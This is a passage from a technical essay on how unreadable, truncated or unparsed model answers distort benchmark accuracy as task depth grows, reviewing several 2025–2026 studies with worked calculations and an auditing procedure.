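In the row for repeated attempts, each attempt is assumed to have the same chance of success. The apparent effect of depth is a third smaller under the last scoring rule than under the first, though the model is the same.

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers, service errors and missing items as wrong. Every model is therefore scored on the same number of questions and can't raise its score by skipping hard ones. The rule also penalizes some sensible replies. When the testers removed the images from questions, GPT-5 models sometimes returned valid JSON with no answer and a note that the figure was missing, and these replies scored zero.

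*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) retries unreadable outputs and calculates its results only from those that eventually parse. The number of usable outputs ranged from 554 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 626 for several other models. If 626 is the full set, Gemini's results leave out 11.5% of the cases, which may be harder than the rest. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, had 626 readable outputs and scored 0.00% on one measure of logical consistency, so unreadable outputs cannot explain that score.

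Metrics in the same study can treat lost answers differently. *LeanReviewBench* counts them as wrong when calculating accuracy but leaves them out of precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall). A model that gave readable answers only to easy questions could therefore have a high F1 and a low accuracy. *ABCD* picks a random option when it finds no answer. For most models, about 98% of outputs followed the format, so on ten-option questions the guesses add only about 0.2 points.

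Retries can also favor easier or luckier runs. If a long, confused run hits the limit and the next attempt is short, the score includes only the short one, which is more likely to be correct.

Majority voting hides losses even more. The tester generates several outputs per problem and takes the most common answer, usually ignoring outputs without one. With ten independent outputs and a PAR of 70%, the chance of losing all ten is about 6 in a million, so the benchmark would show almost no lost answers. Leaving out unfinished outputs often makes the vote more accurate, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest using length to identify unreliable outputs. But leaving them out can also make the vote wrong. Suppose four of ten outputs would reach the correct total after 5,000 tokens, three stop early with 43, and the other three each give a different wrong total. A limit of 4,096 tokens cuts off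 the four correct outputs, so 43 wins the vote.

Losses distort a comparison most when they are more common in one condition than in another. *AMEL* (2026) tests whether earlier turns in a conversation change a model's yes-or-no judgments. The parser found no label in 9.7% of replies without earlier turns and in 6.3% of replies that followed mostly negative judgments. The measured effect was −0.17 standard deviations. Filling in the missing labels in the two most extreme ways gave −0.025 and −0.32, so the missing labels could change the size of the effect but not its direction. Studies of task depth have the same problem whenever PAR falls with depth.

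### Auditing the lost answers

An audit can count the losses caused by the test, but it needs the complete raw outputs, with the token count and stop code for each.

The audit should start with a random sample of lost outputs for each model and depth, or all of them if there are fewer than about 100. The samples should be separate because a few models can account for most of the losses. In *AMEL*, two of the twelve models produced 68% of the unreadable replies. If a random sample of 100 contains no readable answers, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 3% of the lost outputs it was drawn from contain one. The audit should also include some outputs that the parser scored as correct or wrong, since the ARC-Challenge results show that a parser can extract the wrong letter without reporting a failure.

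The next step is for people to read the outputs without seeing the solutions, because someone who knows that the total is 33 may mistake a 33 in the working for the answer. *LogicSkills* (2026) separates extraction from correctness in a similar way. GPT-4o compared 100 outputs with the extracted answers and flagged five, and a person then checked those five and ten others. One was a clear error, in which the model had changed its answer partway through and the extractor had kept the old one. One error in 100 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.4%.

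The readers then assign a cause to each output:

| What the reader finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A final answer in the required form | Parser | Fix the parser |
| A clear final answer in another form | Model or prompt | Report accuracy with and without it |
| A format that follows one of two conflicting instructions | Prompt | Rewrite the prompt and run the test again |
| An empty or unfinished reply at the token limit | Token limit or repetition loop | Rerun a sample with a higher limit |
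| An empty reply with a service error | Service | Send the request again |
| A finished reply that never settles on an answer | Model | Keep it as lost |

The cause of some losses is debatable. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* sorted its parsing failures into contradictory answers (47%), answers buried in very long text (31%) and endless repetition (22%), and attributed all of them to the models. A buried answer could just as well be blamed on the parser. These percentages cover only six or seven outputs.

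Finally, it is best to run the corrected parser on every saved output at every depth, because it may also change answers that were readable before. In *AMEL*, the first parser had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked them first. Correcting it changed 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes" but only reduced the share of unreadable replies from 8.32% to 7.85%. The measured effect grew from −0.14 to −0.17 standard deviations, mostly because of replies that had never counted as unreadable.

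In the invented table of outcomes, suppose the new parser recovers 20 of the 25 malformed outputs at 100 steps, 15 of them correct, and six of the eight at 10 steps, all correct. If nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 43.5% at 100 steps and 88.8% at 10, and the drop between them shrinks from 46.2 points to 45.3. The 170 truncated outputs at 100 steps need a new run with a higher limit, because they contain no answer for a parser to recover.

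## Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

Panda and colleagues reran truncated outputs with a higher limit. They also measured PAR at ten procedure lengths, so their results show directly how the loss of answers grows as a task gets longer.

### The task and the look-back

Each problem is a list of arithmetic steps with two input numbers, x and y. This one has five steps:

```
S1 = x
S2 = y
Step 1: S3 = S2 * S1
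Step 2: S4 = S3 - S1
Step 3: S5 = S4 + S3
Step 4: S6 = S5 / S4
Step 5: S7 = S6 + S4
Return S7
```

With x = 6 and y = 2, the steps give 12, 6, 18, 3 and 9, so the correct reply is `<answer>9</answer>`. The prompt supplies the method, so the model only has to carry it out and keep track of the values.

The look-back, written *k*, limits how far back a step can reach. For each step, the test generator picks an operation and two different values from the *k* most recent ones. When *k* is 1, only one value is available, so each step probably combines the previous value with y, as in the paper's sample prompt.

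The five input settings are decimals between 0 and 1, whole numbers between 1 and 10, whole numbers between 10 and 100, and decimals in each of those last two ranges. A procedure uses only addition, only subtraction, only multiplication, only division, or a mixture. Panda and colleagues tested all 25 combinations with a look-back of one. They tested only mixtures with look-backs of two to seven, which adds 30 datasets. Each of the 55 datasets has 100 procedures at each length from 5 to 95 steps, in intervals of ten, for a total of 55,000 problems. With 5,500 problems per length, the 95% interval for one model's PAR at one length is at most about 1.3 points either way.

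The number of steps can exceed the task depth because some steps don't affect the result. In one published five-step example, no later step uses S6, so a model could skip it and still get the right answer. With a look-back of seven, each of the next seven steps has a 5/7 chance of not using a given value. About one value in ten, (5/7)⁷, is therefore never used, which makes a 95-step procedure slightly less deep than its length suggests.

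### Running and scoring the models

The latest version of the paper covers 15 open models, most of them reasoning models. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, and the largest, Kimi K2.5, has about a trillion.

Panda and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the next token with the highest score (greedy decoding). The token limit was 32,768. If an output reached the limit without a correct answer, they ran the problem again with the longest output the model supports. Most of the answers that remained lost should therefore come from outputs that ended without a valid tag or were still unfinished at the model's own maximum.

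They use six metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | Share of outputs whose first tagged answer is correct to three decimal places |
| Correct@Any | Share of outputs with at least one correct tagged answer |
| Parseable answer rate (PAR) | Share of outputs with at least one tagged answer |
| Answer position | Where the first tagged answer appears, as a percentage of the output's length |
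| Step-following behavior | Whether the output has fewer numbered steps than the procedure (under-execution), the same number, or more (over-execution) |
| Correct prefix | Share of the steps that the model gets right before its first error |

First-answer accuracy and Correct@Any differ by only 0.03 points on average, or about 18 of a model's 55,000 outputs. Models almost never gave a wrong answer and then a right one, so the parser's use of the first answer hardly affects the results here.

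Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Nemotron-3-Nano and Sarvam-30B often gave an answer within the first 100 to 200 tokens and then continued for a very long time. Answer position shows this pattern, but PAR does not, because it counts these outputs as readable even if the model never stopped properly.

### How far accuracy and PAR fell

Average first-answer accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. PAR fell by 24.63 points, according to the text of the paper. The models differed widely:

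| Model | Accuracy over all lengths | Fall in PAR, 5 to 95 steps (points) | Rise in under-execution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 2.0% | −4.8 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6% | 4.4 | 53.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3% | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.0% | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 15.3 | 39.8 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 49.0% | 15.5 | 23.4 |
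| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B-Reasoning | 46.4% | 16.7 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 31.0% | 24.5 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.9% | 36.9 | 17.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 33.8% | 39.9 | 38.9 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.2% | 42.4 | 38.1 |
| Sarvam-30B | 12.1% | 51.0 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.7% | 60.8 | 45.8 |

PAR falls by an average of 23.8 points across the 15 models, not the published 24.63. Without Kimi K2.5 the average is 24.64, so the published figure probably comes from an earlier version with 14 models. That version also reports 61% accuracy at 5 steps.

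The average describes most of the models poorly. The median fall is 16.6 points, and the five models at the bottom of the table account for 65% of the total fall. Size explains only part of the difference. The three largest models lost 12 to 13 points each, but Sarvam-30B lost 51 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost only 4.4. The table shows changes in PAR rather than its level, so a model with a small fall may have started low.

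Olmo-3-7B-Think's PAR even rose slightly, but its answers were nearly all wrong. On one procedure whose correct result was 8, it answered 42, the number the prompt uses to illustrate the answer format. Such an output counts as readable even though it contains no attempt at the problem.

Models were also less accurate when they had to reach further back, averaging 18.43 points lower with a look-back of seven than with a look-back of one. Accuracy was 34.74 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, and 22.06 points lower on mixed procedures than on those with a single operation. The effects of look-back and mixing operations are hard to separate because every procedure with a look-back above one is mixed. Unless the look-back comparison uses only mixed procedures, some of the 18.43-point difference may come from mixing operations.

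### Skipped steps and first errors

Under-execution rose for every model, by 25.3 points on average, which is close to the average fall in PAR. The table gives only weak evidence that the outputs with missing steps are the ones with missing answers. Across the 15 models, the correlation between the two changes is 0.47, which could be due to chance with so few models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking had the largest rise in under-execution and almost no fall in PAR. On long procedures, it often wrote out fewer steps than the task required but still gave an answer.

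The step counts are also rough because they depend on finding the word "Step" followed by a number. The paper's sample outputs for one five-step procedure show how the counts can mislead. In one sample, Olmo-3-7B-Think worked through the procedure correctly but labeled the two inputs as steps 1 and 2, so the output counts as seven steps and as over-execution. Mistral-7B-Instruct calculated every value correctly but used a numbered list without the word "Step", which counts as no steps. gpt-oss-120b gave only the tagged answer, 8, which was correct but also counts as no steps.

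gpt-oss-120b often did this, so its small rise in under-execution doesn't mean that it wrote out the steps reliably. It left them out on short procedures too. Panda and colleagues accept that the pattern matching affects the counts. They argue that it is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because under-execution rises steadily with length while accuracy and PAR fall.

The correct prefix is more informative because it compares the values in the working with the true ones. It fell from 88.8% of the steps in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step procedures. The models still completed more correct steps before the first error in the 95-step procedures, about 27 compared with 4.4.

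The decline could occur even if errors don't become more likely as the procedure goes on. If a model has a constant 3.9% chance of error at each step, its correct prefix averages 89% of a 5-step procedure and 25% of a 95-step one, close to the measured figures. But at that error rate, it would complete only about 2% of the 95-step procedures without an error, and actual accuracy was 20%. This is probably because the measured figures average together strong models on easy operations, which often finish without a mistake, and weak models on hard operations, which fail within a few steps.

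### How much of the fall comes from lost answers

Lost answers made up 28.8% of all incorrect outputs at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95. Together with average accuracy, these shares are enough for a rough split of the 43-point fall. The split is a calculation from averages, not a result that Panda and colleagues report:

| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| Lost | 0.288 × 37.0 = 10.7% | 0.431 × 80.0 = 34.5% |
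| Wrong but readable | 26.3% | 45.5% |
| PAR | 89.3% | 65.5% |
| Conditional accuracy | 63.0/89.3 = 70.5% | 20.0/65.5 = 30.5% |

The midpoint rule then gives:

- Lost answers: (0.893 − 0.655) × (0.705 + 0.305)/2 ≈ 0.120
- Wrong answers: (0.705 − 0.305) × (0.893 + 0.655)/2 ≈ 0.310

About 12 of the 43 points come from lost answers and 31 from wrong ones. The split is similar when starting from the earlier version's 61%, with lost answers accounting for 11.6 of 41 points.

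This calculation only works if "incorrect" includes the lost outputs. It gives a fall in PAR of 23.8 points, which matches the average for the 15 models in the PAR table. If the percentages were the ratio of lost answers to readable wrong ones, PAR would have fallen by only 15.8 points. The match confirms the size of the fall but not the two PAR levels, which could both be too high or too low by the same amount.

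The share of unreadable answers rose by 23.8 points, but many of those answers would have been wrong even if readable. If PAR had stayed at 89.3% while conditional accuracy still fell to 30.5%, accuracy at 95 steps would have been 27.3% instead of 20%, a gain of about 7 points.

Recovering every lost answer at both lengths would have changed the drop in accuracy even less if those answers had been right as often as the readable ones. Accuracy would have fallen from 70.5% at 5 steps to 30.5% at 95, or by 40 points instead of 43. If every lost answer had been wrong at 5 steps and right at 95, accuracy would have fallen by only 8.5 points, but this is an extreme assumption.

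The 12-point figure is also rough because splitting the averages can give a different result from averaging each model's split. If a model that always answers wrongly stops giving readable answers, average PAR falls but accuracy doesn't. Mistral-7B-Instruct is close to this case. Its PAR fell by 15.3 points, but with an accuracy of 1.5% it had almost no correct answers to lose.

For some models, the published numbers put bounds on how much of the drop in accuracy lost answers can explain. They show that two models with similar drops can fail in very different ways. Accuracy fell by more than 55 points for both Qwen3-4B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen's PAR fell by 4.4 points, so lost answers can explain at most that much of its drop. The DeepSeek model's accuracy at 5 steps must have been above 55%, so its conditional accuracy there was too. Even if every readable answer at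 95 steps was wrong, the midpoint rule attributes at least 60.8 × 0.275 ≈ 17 points of its drop to lost answers, and the true figure could be much higher.

The average PAR also suggests that some losses do not depend on length. It falls from 89.3% at 5 steps to 65.5% at 95 steps, which corresponds to a constant chance of loss of about 0.34% per step. At that rate, the models would lose only 1.7% of answers in the first five steps, but they lost 10.7%. Roughly nine points of the loss would then be present at any length, for example because a model sometimes omits the closing tag. This estimate assumes that the chance of loss per step is constant, which cannot be tested with only two lengths.

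### Conflicting instructions in the prompt

The prompt may be one source of that fixed loss. It includes the instructions "Show all intermediate steps clearly" and "The output must contain only the tagged answer", and it also bans any text before or after the tags. A model cannot follow all of these instructions in its visible output. Another instruction begins with "That line must be in the format", although nothing before it mentions a line.

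Models handled the conflict differently. gpt-oss-120b often gave only the answer. In the sample output from Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model first answered 12, then calculated all the steps correctly and reached 8, but gave 12 again as the final result. The output also included a remark that the answer was incorrect because it included additional text. The ban on text before the tags may have encouraged the model to commit to an answer before working through the steps.

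The effect of the conflict probably depends on task length. If it removed the same share of every model's answers at every length, PAR would be lower overall but would not fall as tasks got longer. A model that skips the written steps can still manage five operations, but 95 are much harder. A model that writes all the steps produces a longer output at 95 steps, with more opportunities to drift from the required format.

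It is also unclear whether the conflict raises or lowers PAR. When Manik and Wang removed a similar conflict from their prompt, accuracy rose sharply, but so did the share of missing answers. A fair test would run the same procedures with a prompt that asks for the steps first and one tagged answer at the end. If PAR still fell by about 24 points, the conflict could not be the main cause of the drop.

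The prompt's examples also contain `<answer>42</answer>` twice, so if a model repeated the instructions before starting, the parser would wrongly read 42 as its first answer. This can't have hidden many correct answers, because Correct@Any is not well above first-answer accuracy. It could still have raised PAR if some outputs contained the copied 42 and no other answer.

### One greedy run per problem

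Each model's score comes from one greedy output per problem, apart from the reruns at the token limit. The paper's confidence intervals are at most ±0.43 points, but they account only for the choice of problems, not for variation between runs.

Greedy decoding removes the random choice of tokens, but outputs can still vary. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt through Qwen3-8B with vLLM, the software that Panda and colleagues used. Starting at the 58th token, the output for eight copies of the prompt processed together differed from the output for a single copy. The outputs for 32 and 128 copies matched the single-copy output. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that such differences occur but not how often.

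*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the size of the effect by comparing greedy outputs across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The models tested included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had the largest fall in PAR in the arithmetic test. In a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 points, and output length varied by up to 9,000 tokens. With a 32-bit format, the variation in accuracy almost disappeared.

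That competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. If the variation is independent between problems, the same instability would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points over 5,500 procedures, which is too small to explain a fall of 60.8 points.

Greedy decoding is a bigger concern because it makes repetition loops more likely. A higher temperature might have preserved more answers, especially on long procedures. Raising the token limit doesn't help with these loops, since a greedy rerun tends to follow the same path into the same loop and repeat itself for longer. The PAR figures therefore apply to these models at temperature 0, and the models' developers may recommend other settings.

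### Very large and very small numbers

Longer procedures also produce more extreme numbers. The median result in the multiplication tasks is about 6 × 10³¹, and the largest is 1.43 × 10¹⁹⁰. When y is close to 100, each multiplication adds about two digits. A model that writes out every result in full over 95 steps would need roughly 9,100 digits, not counting the working for each multiplication. As procedures get longer, the steps therefore get harder and the number of tokens increases.

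The scoring rule rounds to three decimal places, which treats very large and very small results differently. Rounding does not change a 32-digit whole number, so a model can fail because of one wrong digit. The smallest division result, 1.82 × 10⁻⁴⁴, rounds to zero, so a model that answers 0 is marked correct. Part of the measured fall in accuracy therefore reflects the size of the numbers and how the test compares them.

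Panda and colleagues compared the size of the expected values for correct and incorrect answers and found no consistent pattern. Nemotron-3-Nano and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were more accurate when the expected values were larger, while some other models showed little difference. They concluded that size contributes to the failures, particularly in multiplication and division, but doesn't explain the whole decline.

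On the addition tasks, where the numbers stay small, gpt-oss-120b got 99.7% right and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 99.9% right. An answer must be readable to be correct, so at most 0.3% and 0.1% of their answers were unreadable. Even if all of these occurred at 95 steps, PAR there would be at least 97% for gpt-oss-120b and 99% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A long procedure alone was therefore not enough to make these two models lose their answers, and their overall falls in PAR of about 13 points must come almost entirely from the other operations.

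However, the addition tasks may not require a model to track its state over 95 steps. If each step adds y to the previous value, as in the sample prompt, the result after *n* steps is x + ny, which takes one multiplication and one addition. The largest expected result, 9,560, is consistent with this pattern, since inputs of up to 100 would allow at most 100 + 95 × 100 = 9,600. A stronger test would add a different small number at every step, as in Sinha and colleagues' running totals, which would keep the values short and remove the shortcut.

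### The choice of models

Panda and colleagues did not test any commercial frontier models. Nine of their 15 models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the averages give each of them the same weight as Kimi K2.5. For the three largest models, PAR falls by an average of 12.6 points, about half the average fall for all 15.

In at least one of these larger models, gpt-oss-120b, lost answers explain less than a quarter of the decline in accuracy. Accuracy fell by more than 55 points, while PAR fell by 13.3 points. Most of the decline came from wrong answers that the parser could read.

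## Running out of tokens before the answer

Panda and colleagues reran outputs that hit the token limit with a higher limit, so truncation probably explains few of their lost answers. Many tests have a lower limit and no second run. In those tests, a model can get every step right and still score zero, because truncation removes the end of the output, where the answer is.

### How depth uses up the limit

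Suppose that a model working on a longer version of the running sum uses 300 tokens to restate the problem, 60 tokens for each addition and 20 tokens for the tagged answer. With *t* steps, the output is 320 + 60t tokens long. Under a limit of 8,192 tokens, the deepest task with a readable answer has

(8,192 − 320) / 60 ≈ 131 steps.

The model finishes with 12 tokens left at 131 steps, but at 132 the limit cuts the output off about halfway through the last addition. If the model never makes a mistake, its accuracy is 100% at 131 steps and 0% at 132.

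Real outputs vary in length, which makes the drop more gradual. If the length has a standard deviation of 15% around its average, the same error-free model gives these results:

| Steps | Average tokens needed | Readable and correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,320 | 98% |
| 120 | 7,520 | 72% |
| 131 | 8,180 | 50% |
| 150 | 9,320 | 21% |
| 170 | 10,520 | 7% |

Conditional accuracy stays at 100% throughout, which shows that the model's arithmetic isn't breaking down. Someone who saw only the accuracy might conclude that it does, somewhere after 100 steps.

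The longest task a model can finish depends on how much it writes per step and how quickly its working grows as the task gets longer. If it checks every addition and uses 120 tokens per step, it can finish 65 steps instead of 131. Doubling the limit to 16,384 tokens raises the maximum from 131 steps to 267. But if the model also repeats all earlier totals at every step, at 10 tokens each, doubling the limit only raises the maximum from 34 steps to 51. In the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves, doubling the limit allows one more disk.

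### Long working and loops in TRACEBench

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, looked at what happens to answers under the same 8,192-token limit. The questions in their benchmark, TRACEBench, are about the order of events and use Allen's interval algebra, a system of 13 possible relations between two periods of time, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". For example, a model might be told that A is after C and B is during C, then have to decide whether A is after B. The answer is yes, because B ends before C does.

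The difficulty score is the number of events to the power of 1.75, multiplied by the average weight of the stated relations. "Before" has a weight of 1 and "overlaps" a weight of 2, because "overlaps" puts more conditions on the start and end points. The easiest of the six levels has a score of 10, with three events and two stated relations, and the hardest has a score of 185, with 16 events and about 60 relations. Each level has 200 questions.

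The score only roughly measures task depth. At the hardest level, the prompt gives the relation for half of the 120 possible pairs of events, so a short proof may exist among many useless combinations. Models probably use some of the extra tokens to search for the right facts rather than to work through a longer chain of necessary steps.

After working through the problem, the model must write a JSON object that lists its reasoning steps and ends with a final answer. A program checks each listed step against a solver. Zhou and colleagues count an output as "true reasoning" if the answer and every step are correct, and as "spurious guessing" if the answer is correct but at least one step is wrong. An output the program cannot read is a parse failure.

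The models tested were DeepSeek-R1, four smaller models distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs), Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In all eight, true reasoning became rarer as difficulty increased, with an average correlation of −0.96. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no parse failures at any difficulty level. DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens on 74 of the 200 hardest questions, compared with at most 18 at any other level.

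Adding the published rates of true reasoning and spurious guessing gives the number of correct answers at the hardest level:

| Model | Readable | Correct | PAR | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 200 | 195 | 100% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 200 | 175 | 100% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 126 | 125 | 63% | 99.2% |

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 62.5%, 25 points below GPT-5-mini's, but at most one of its readable answers was wrong. Every listed step was also valid in 121 of the 125 correct answers, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

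The 99.2% probably overstates DeepSeek-R1's performance, because the limit removed the questions that took it longest. Spurious guesses made up 12.5% of its outputs at the second-hardest level and 2.0% at the hardest. The rate probably fell because the outputs in which the model would have made a mistake were among the 74 that the limit cut off, rather than because it reasoned more carefully on harder questions.

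Zhou and colleagues then read 20 random parse failures from each of the six models that had any. They sorted them into broken format, "reasoning explosion" (valid working that grew too long) and "degenerative loops" (endless repetition of a step or phrase):

| Model | Broken format | Reasoning explosion | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 2 | 3 | 15 |
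| Distilled Qwen-14B | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Distilled Qwen-32B | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

A higher token limit would therefore do little for five of the six models, since only seven of their 100 sampled failures came from working that was still making progress. It could help DeepSeek-R1 a great deal, because all 20 of its sampled failures were of this kind, although the true share could be as low as about 84%. The claim that its long working was valid rests on people reading it, because the automatic check needs a complete JSON object and these outputs broke off before finishing one.

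Zhou and colleagues call both kinds of truncation "context window exhaustion" and describe it as a limit of the models. But they set the 8,192-token limit themselves, and Shojaee and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. The 74 lost answers are evidence of how much DeepSeek-R1 writes on these questions, but without a rerun at a higher limit, we can't tell whether it can solve them.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

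The best-known argument about truncation concerns a test with a much higher token limit, in which Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models four puzzles at increasing sizes. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, which they called a collapse. Lawsen replied in June 2025 that limits on output length caused the collapse. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

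On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Solving eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, which is about 4% of the 64,000 available.

The collapse comes well before the token limit, as Lawsen conceded when correcting the reply. The first version's stronger argument assumed that a model writes out the complete list of moves again at every step. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, almost exactly where the collapse began. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models go straight to the final list instead.

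The other puzzles fit the token limit even less well:

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Does the token limit explain the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 moves | No, the list takes about 2,550 tokens |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 disks or more | 8,191 moves or more | Yes, the list doesn't fit |
| Checker Jumping, 4 checkers of each color | 24 moves | No |
| River Crossing, 3 pairs | 11 moves | No |
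| River Crossing, 6 pairs or more | None | No, the puzzle is impossible |
| Blocks World, 30 blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | Not the list itself, though the search for a plan may be long |

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. Lawsen noticed that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so the test had marked models as failing a puzzle that has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks. Neither change affects the collapse at smaller sizes.

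In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 to 50 of the 255 moves. In River Crossing with three pairs, it could come as early as the fourth move. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help in the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Removing random sampling did not help either. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks, while with sampling it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

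Lawsen's fallback explanation is that models stop early because they expect the list to be too long. A user who repeated the Hanoi test found an output that ended "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This surely accounts for some failures on large puzzles. But it doesn't explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found in the lists, because stopping early only leaves a list incomplete. It also doesn't explain failures on a puzzle whose solution takes only 11 moves, which is short enough to write out in full.

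Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing in the reply and, according to the technology news site The Decoder, has described the paper as a joke full of errors. But its arithmetic about disks and its point about impossible crossings can be checked independently, and both are correct.

### Shorter working on harder puzzles

The models used more tokens in their working as puzzle size increased, then fewer near the point of collapse, although most outputs were far below the limit. This finding is the hardest to reconcile with truncation. The decline was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues kept the result in the version they published at NeurIPS, and they see it as a sign of a basic limit on how reasoning models use extra computation.

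Lawrence Chan of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, disagrees. In the post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan warns against overlooking mundane explanations for test results. A model that recognizes it would have to write thousands of error-prone moves may look for another way, which Chan calls "evidence of good judgment". This explanation is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks but much less so for short puzzles. It's impossible to tell from the token counts alone whether a model took a sensible shortcut or gave up.

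Shojaee and colleagues analyzed 25 outputs per model at each size and kept only those in the requested format. An output that hit the token limit before giving a list of moves would presumably have been excluded. If many were excluded, the average length of the working near the collapse would be lower, because truncated outputs are the longest. The filter also makes it impossible to tell from the study how often answers were lost.

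Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested the truncation explanation more directly. They gave models a list of links between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. They varied the search depth, which is how many steps ahead a model must look to tell which branch leads to the goal, from 2 to 800, and checked the stop code of every response for truncation. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini rarely hit the length limit, yet their accuracy dropped sharply at a search depth of about 100 to 200. Their token use peaked at medium depths and then declined, as in the Apple puzzles. The two models without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, did hit the limit.

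A second comparison, on tasks that were simple chains without branches, is even more convincing. Accuracy still fell as the chains got longer, but all models were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in path order. The prompt and the correct answer were just as long in both cases, so the length of the answer can't have caused the failures. The models had trouble finding the next link in a shuffled list. This shows that accuracy and token use can fall together without truncation, though it doesn't rule out truncation for the Hanoi puzzles.

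Lawsen's last piece of evidence is a test with 15 disks. The full solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 328,000 tokens, so Lawsen asked instead for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the moves. Several models did this in under 5,000 tokens with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen gives no figures and says there were too few trials for a proper sample. The function shows that the models know the algorithm, but not that they could carry it out, because the computer that runs the function keeps track of the disks. Asking for a function therefore removes nearly all of the task depth as well as the token problem.

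### When truncated outputs count as wrong answers

A run that is cut off can still produce a readable answer. Rathva (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction*, gave 15 competition problems to three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-Reasoning-14B) with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Only 11 of the 45 runs gave a correct answer. When a run hit the limit, the parser could take a number from the unfinished working and record it as the answer. On one problem, two models were one step from the solution, and the extracted number was reported with 100% confidence. These outputs would count as readable under PAR.

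Rathva sorts the errors into three tiers:

- In the first tier, the limit cuts off a sound approach. This accounts for 8 of 11 errors, with a 95% confidence interval that Rathva gives as 48% to 91%.
- The second tier covers 2 of the 11 errors, in which several models make the same invalid step and reach the same wrong answer.
- The third tier has one example, in which a model disproves its own answer and submits it anyway.

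The example in the third tier comes from the study's only reported rerun at a higher limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, QwQ-32B ran out on a problem whose answer is 797, and the parser recorded 16,777,192. With 8,192 tokens, the model finished with 505 left. It proposed 34, correctly showed that 34 fails, and then gave 34 as its answer. Because a model can still be wrong when it has enough tokens to finish, it is unknown how many of the 8 problems cut short in the first tier the models would have solved with a higher limit.

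Rathva recommends that testers report the stop code, because 11 of the 12 runs that ended naturally were correct. The advice is sound, but the counts are inconsistent. Rathva also reports that all three models ended naturally on one problem with the answer 196 instead of 756, which would make three of the natural endings wrong rather than one. The figure of 8 of 11 must also refer to problems rather than runs, since 34 runs were wrong. If only 12 runs ended naturally, the token limit cut off the other 33, and truncation was involved in nearly every failure.

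Taking a majority vote among the three models didn't help either. It corrected no errors and turned one correct answer into a wrong one. QwQ-32B and the distilled model failed on almost the same problems, as expected if the long problems exceed the token limit for both.

### Cut-off working compared with no working

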